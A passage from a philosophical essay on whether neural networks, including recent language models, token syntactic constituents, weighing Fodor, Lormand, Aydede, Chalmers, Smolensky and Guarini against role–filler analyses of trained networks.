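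Fodor and McLaughlin could accept this result, because their claim concerns what happens inside a system and not only its outputs. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, also requires the parts of a complex symbol to be literal parts of it, in space, in time or in both. But the example makes it hard to see why literal parts should matter to psychology, because both networks would draw the same inferences, make the same mistakes and respond the same way to corresponding edits.

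A system has a language of thought if its representations have a syntax and its processes respond to that syntax. Aydede concludes that it doesn't matter whether the constituents of a representation literally occur in it. A formal system such as propositional logic doesn't depend on any particular notation. It requires that different sentences get different representations, and that there are effective procedures for combining sentences and for recovering the parts and the way they were combined. Both strings of symbols and Gödel numbers meet these conditions, so on this view the number 1944 can represent "not P".

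An untrained network or a cipher could also pass these tests of notation. Aydede excludes both by also requiring that the system's processes be causally sensitive to the syntax. His position thus combines a weak test of recoverability with a demanding test of use. It also makes part of the dispute empirical. He reads Fodor and McLaughlin as claiming that, by natural law, only literal constituents can support structure-sensitive processing, and he finds that their only argument for this is to ask how else it could work.

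### Using a code without taking it apart

Chalmers answered that question with an experiment he first published in 1990. He used a recursive auto-associative memory, a network that compresses the parts of a tree into one vector and can expand that vector back into the parts. It encoded 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and the 125 matching passives, each as a vector of 13 numbers. A second network then learned from 75 of these pairs to turn the vector of an active sentence directly into the vector of its passive. For the other 50 active sentences, every output vector decoded to the correct passive, and the reverse transformation worked equally well.

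Chalmers argues that a classical program must extract the parts of a sentence before it can rearrange them, while his network transforms the sentence's whole vector at once. The network can therefore use the structure in the vector even though no constituent occurs in it separately. If this is right, Fodor and McLaughlin are wrong that structure-sensitive processing requires constituents to occur separately.

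Tensor products make it easy to see how such an operation could work. In the example from the first section, "cats chase dogs" had the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiply each row by the matrix

P = rows (1, 1) and (0, −1).

The first row becomes (1, 1) and the second becomes (1, 0), which gives the matrix of "dogs chase cats". P turns the agent's role vector into the patient's and the patient's into the agent's, so

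(f ⊗ agent)P = f ⊗ patient

for any filler f, and the same holds the other way round. The multiplication exchanges the roles in every sentence without at any point computing the vector for "cat" or "dog".

Chalmers's experiment is a weaker demonstration than the 100% result suggests. The memory network had trained on all 250 sentences, so only the transformation of the test sentences was new. Each slot had five possible fillers, so each filler appeared about 15 times in its slot among the 75 sentences used to train the transformation. The transformation network had to handle new combinations of familiar filler–role pairs, but no new pairs. It also had a layer of 13 hidden units, and Chalmers doesn't report whether anything like a separate constituent appeared there.

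Lormand accepts that codes like these have no literal parts but denies that a mind could manage with them alone. He compares them to abbreviations, which save space in memory but must be expanded before anyone can reason with them. Suppose one vector stores the belief that there is a cup with coffee and white sugar. To plan breakfast, the system would have to regenerate symbols for the cup, the coffee and the sugar, and keep them together to preserve the information that the coffee is in the cup. Lormand holds that those symbols, used together, are a complex symbol with literal parts.

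The role exchange above is a counterexample if Lormand means that every structure-sensitive operation needs expansion. He may still be right about many operations. A network that reverses a list must eventually write out each letter, so every letter occurs separately at the output. How much of the work a network does before that point is an open question.

Language models complicate the dispute because they never rely on one compressed vector for a whole sentence. GPT-OSS keeps a vector for every token, and in its first layer the vector for "spy" is the same in every sentence because the model adds no position code to it. The word therefore occurs literally whenever the model processes a sentence containing it, but this is little more than a copy of the input. Later layers add information about other words and about the word's role, which makes the strict criterion much harder to apply. The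 small networks with a single vector are a clearer test of whether structure-sensitive processing needs literal constituents.

### From the experiments to tokened constituents

The experiments of recent years allow a more direct argument that trained networks token constituents:

1. The network's vectors are close to sums of role–filler terms.
2. The same filler and role vectors also predict pairs that were missing from the fit.
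3. Exchanging one term for another changes the network's behaviour as predicted.
4. Whatever plays this causal part is tokened.
5. Therefore the network tokens constituents.

McCoy and colleagues provide evidence for the first three statements but don't assert the fourth. They come close when they write that the symbolic structure must in some sense be "present" (their quotation marks) in the full stop's vector, or a decoder wouldn't have come to rely on it.

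A formula can approximate a network's vectors without describing their actual structure. Ancient astronomers predicted the paths of planets quite well by adding up circular motions, though planets don't move in circles. The formula fitted to language models' vectors also leaves some of their variation unexplained. If "cat" as agent contributes something slightly different in each sentence, there may be no single constituent that occurs every time.

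Variation alone doesn't prevent tokening, however. No two handwritten a's are alike, but they are all tokens of the same letter. According to Aydede, tokening requires a reliable way of assigning tokens to types that never assigns one token to two types. By this standard, the leftover variation matters only if it leads the network to confuse one filler or role with another. High substitution accuracy and successful edits are evidence that it mostly doesn't.

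Smolensky replied that constituents are approximate. Lormand discusses his best-known example, a set of units that represent a cup with coffee by features such as "hot liquid" and "burnt odour". Removing the units for an empty cup leaves a representation of coffee as found in a cup, since one of its features is contact with porcelain. The same procedure would leave a representation of burnt-smelling granules for coffee in a can, and of brown beans for coffee on a tree. Smolensky held that only a family resemblance unites these patterns.

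Lormand replies that the units simply represent a hot brown liquid with a burnt smell and a certain shape. This representation is a list of features, each with a fixed meaning, so it looks like an ordinary complex symbol. To treat the liquid, the granules and the beans as the same stuff, a system would need a further symbol for coffee.

Role–filler fits can measure what these two were arguing about. The formula gives a filler the same term wherever it has the same role, so Smolensky's kind of context dependence would show up in the fit's residual, except for any part that a finer set of roles could absorb. The results suggest that trained networks have both a large stable contribution and a smaller one that depends on the combination of words.

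Fodor and McLaughlin objected that "Jack loves Jill" divides into words in only one way, while a vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. Guarini answers that a string has no privileged division either. One could cut the sentence into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and a classical system divides it into words only because it is built to. A tensor product system is likewise built to decompose vectors into fillers and roles, so the right decomposition depends on the architecture in both cases.

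This is a good defence of a network that someone designed to bind and unbind. In a trained network, nobody specified the fillers and roles, so one has to find out which decomposition its later layers respect. The fit doesn't settle this by itself. In the four-number example, the terms were:

| Pair | Fitted term | Another equally good term |
|---|---|---|
| cat as agent | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (6, 1, 0, 0) |
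| dog as agent | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (5, 0, 1, 1) |
| cat as patient | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (−5, 0, 1, −1) |
| dog as patient | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (−4, −1, 0, 0) |

The last column adds (5, 0, 0, 0) to both agent terms and subtracts it from both patient terms. Every sentence has one agent and one patient, so the changes cancel and the sentence vectors stay the same. Testing unseen pairs doesn't help to choose between the columns, because the added constant is the same for every filler and would carry over to new ones. The vectors determine how cat differs from dog in a given role, but not what cat contributes on its own. The contribution of an optional constituent is easier to determine, because a sentence with "clever" can be compared with one that has no adjective.

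A filler and a role can also combine in different ways. McCoy and colleagues note that the major vector symbolic architectures, a family of methods for encoding structure in vectors, are all special cases of their formula, so a good fit doesn't show which of these codes a network uses. McCoy and colleagues are committed only to what the codes share, which is that roles and fillers combine by a form of multiplication and the results are added.

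An edit adds the difference between two vectors. Changing the agent from cat to dog adds (−1, −1, 1, 1), whichever column of the table one uses. The experiment shows that this difference affects the output, but not that a part called "cat as agent" was affecting it before the edit. Similarly, heating a liquid raises its average temperature and speeds up a reaction, but the average temperature isn't one of the ingredients.

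One defence appeals to linearity. When the next layer multiplies the vector by a matrix A, the result is

A(t₁ + t₂ + b) = At₁ + At₂ + Ab,

so each term has its own effect, just as if it had arrived separately. But the same is true of every other way of dividing the vector into a sum, including the one in the last column. It can't single out the terms that correspond to cats and dogs.

A better defence is that edits are selective. If changing the agent alters every answer that depends on the agent and leaves the answers about the patient unchanged, the later layers themselves distinguish the two. We could tell in the same way that a machine treats "A" and "B" on its tape as separate symbols, by what it does when one of them changes. This supports the claim that constituents are causally relevant, on any view that identifies causes by what happens when we change them. Fodor and McLaughlin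 also require a separate thing that does the causing.

**A constituent may play a causal part without occurring.** The Gödel number example shows why a defender of the strict criterion will reject the fourth premise. A machine can replace P with Q in "not P" by multiplying 1944 by 3² = 9 to get 17,496, without having to factorise 1944. Another machine that acts on the formulas would then behave as if it had received "not Q". The edit is systematic and has the predicted effect, yet no numeral for P occurred in "1944".

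The premise therefore replaces the strict meaning of "tokened" with the fourth criterion. Someone who accepts that criterion hardly needs the rest of the argument, which won't persuade anyone who rejects it. But anyone who rejects it still has to say whether constituents occur in the single vector of a network that reverses lists. If they don't, the network has processed structure without them, which Fodor and McLaughlin said could not happen. If they do, a constituent doesn't have to be a literal part of the vector to occur in it.

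### Possible or guaranteed

Fodor and McLaughlin's second defence, in a passage that Chalmers quotes, is that connectionists must explain why systematic thought is necessary as a matter of law, not merely show that it is possible. Smolensky could wire a network so that it can represent aRb exactly when it can represent bRa, but he could just as well wire one that can represent aRb exactly when it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*.

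Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, points out that if the analysis is right, it is doubtful that any connectionist system then in existence would do better than Smolensky's. Guarini replies that connectionism in general is too loosely defined to guarantee anything, but that in the tensor product architecture, once a system has vectors for Jack, Jill, loving and the three roles, the same operations that build "Jack loves Jill" also build "Jill loves Jack".

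That reply doesn't apply to trained networks, whose designers didn't build in tensor products, but Chalmers's does. He thinks the relevant question is whether the system would still become systematic if it developed under other conditions, not whether it would be systematic with different wiring, because a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. A complete theory would have to identify a property that makes networks systematic and explain how networks reliably acquire it. In 1993 he judged that connectionists had done only the first.

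The recent experiments bear on the second. Role–filler structure appeared in perceptrons, recurrent networks and Transformers, and in nearly every copy that McCoy and colleagues trained, so it isn't a lucky result of one design. But the small Transformers of Li and Webb developed a general code for roles only when their training data were varied enough, and many networks fail on combinations left out of their training. A classicist can fairly answer that people don't need such favourable data to think that Jill loves Jack.

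### Eliminativism, implementationalism and limitivism

Philosophers and cognitive scientists draw different conclusions about symbols from the success of neural networks. McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions:

- **Eliminativism** holds that theories of cognition can do without symbols. Symbolic descriptions may be roughly right in places, but the real processes are those of the network.
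- **Implementationalism** holds that a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one. This is Fodor and Pylyshyn's view.
- **Limitivism** holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. Smolensky proposed it in 1988.

McCoy and colleagues argue for limitivism. They take the structure they found as evidence against eliminativism, because even networks without built-in symbols came to depend on it. But they think its imperfections also count against implementationalism, since a true symbol system would have followed every edit and GPT-OSS failed some. As further evidence of imperfection, they cite the decoders that worked better on the fitted vectors than on the real ones.

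The strength of this argument depends on what causes the imperfections. Slightly wrong roles or a badly trained fit would make some edits fail even on a true symbol system, and an eliminativist could attribute the fitted vectors' advantage to averaging.

On Guarini's definition, a lower-level system implements a higher-level description only if that description is a complete, precise and algorithmic account of how the system changes over time. A BASIC program meets this condition as long as the hardware doesn't fail. Smolensky had argued, in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, that many networks have a split-level structure, in which the complete account describes only individual units and the account in terms of representations is incomplete even when the hardware works.

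Fodor and McLaughlin answered that higher-level theories elsewhere in science are also approximate. Chemistry may be less exact than quantum mechanics and still be legitimate. Guarini thinks this misses the point, which was that a classical theory promises a complete account at the level of representations, not that representations are unreal. GPT-OSS, for example, runs on digital hardware that makes practically no errors, so its departures from the role–filler formula are part of what it computes. It therefore doesn't implement a symbol system with exactly these roles and fillers, though it may implement one with others.

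Limitivism also needs evidence about the limit. McCoy and colleagues don't commit to a particular one, but mention endless training, unlimited size, perfect numerical precision and the absence of noise, among others. One could test some of these directly by fitting the formula to models of increasing size or to successive stages of training. If limitivism is right about the limit chosen, the part the formula leaves unexplained should shrink. Feng and Steinhardt's edits to binding tags worked better in larger models, but that result covers only tags, in two families of models from 2023 or earlier.

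If the unexplained part doesn't shrink, it may be useful. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it could let a network combine strict structure with the graded, statistical side of language, which symbolic theories handle badly. They also argue that a symbol system inside a network would be worth having even if the match were exact, because it might tolerate damage better than an ordinary program and could learn from data by small adjustments to its weights.

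### Whether the rival camps can accept the data

An eliminativist can accept every measurement and treat the role–filler formula as a convenient summary of what the weights do, as a gas law summarises the motion of molecules. But it is then hard to maintain that symbolic descriptions are "often misleading", a phrase McCoy and colleagues quote from a 2010 paper by McClelland and colleagues. A description that predicts how a model will respond to dozens of different edits is a good guide to the model's processes, at least on the inputs tested.

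Classicists can keep the strict criterion and deny that these networks have constituents, but then they have to give up the claim that structure-sensitive processing requires constituents. Or they can drop the criterion and accept the networks as a new form of language of thought. Aydede recommends the second course. He warns against calling such networks implementations in the technical sense, because the language of thought hypothesis sets a condition that many different architectures could satisfy, rather than describing one particular program that they could implement.

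The leading classicists did not take that course in the 1990s. *On being systematically connectionist* reported in 1994 that no major classicist had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity in a non-classical way. Smolensky later claimed to have solved the problem in principle with vectors that encode classical trees. Fodor (1997) rejected that claim in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued): Why Smolensky's solution still doesn't work*.

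Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had tried many times to give networks structured representations, so structure can't be the main difference between connectionists and classical theorists. Chalmers adds that compositionality is only one aspect of the mind. Even if networks handled it just as classical theories predict, perception, memory, motor control and judgements of similarity might need a different kind of explanation.

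Trained networks have since raised the question of where their symbols come from, which nobody foresaw in the original debate. Fodor thought that much of the mind's symbolic machinery was innate. The networks that McCoy and colleagues studied almost certainly learned theirs, which shows that learning can produce such structure. But language models learn from text that people wrote, and Griffiths and colleagues (2025), cited by McCoy and colleagues, suggest that symbols may emerge only because symbol users produced the data. Language models also learn from vastly more words than a child hears. A classicist can therefore accept that networks learn symbols and still hold that children must start with some.
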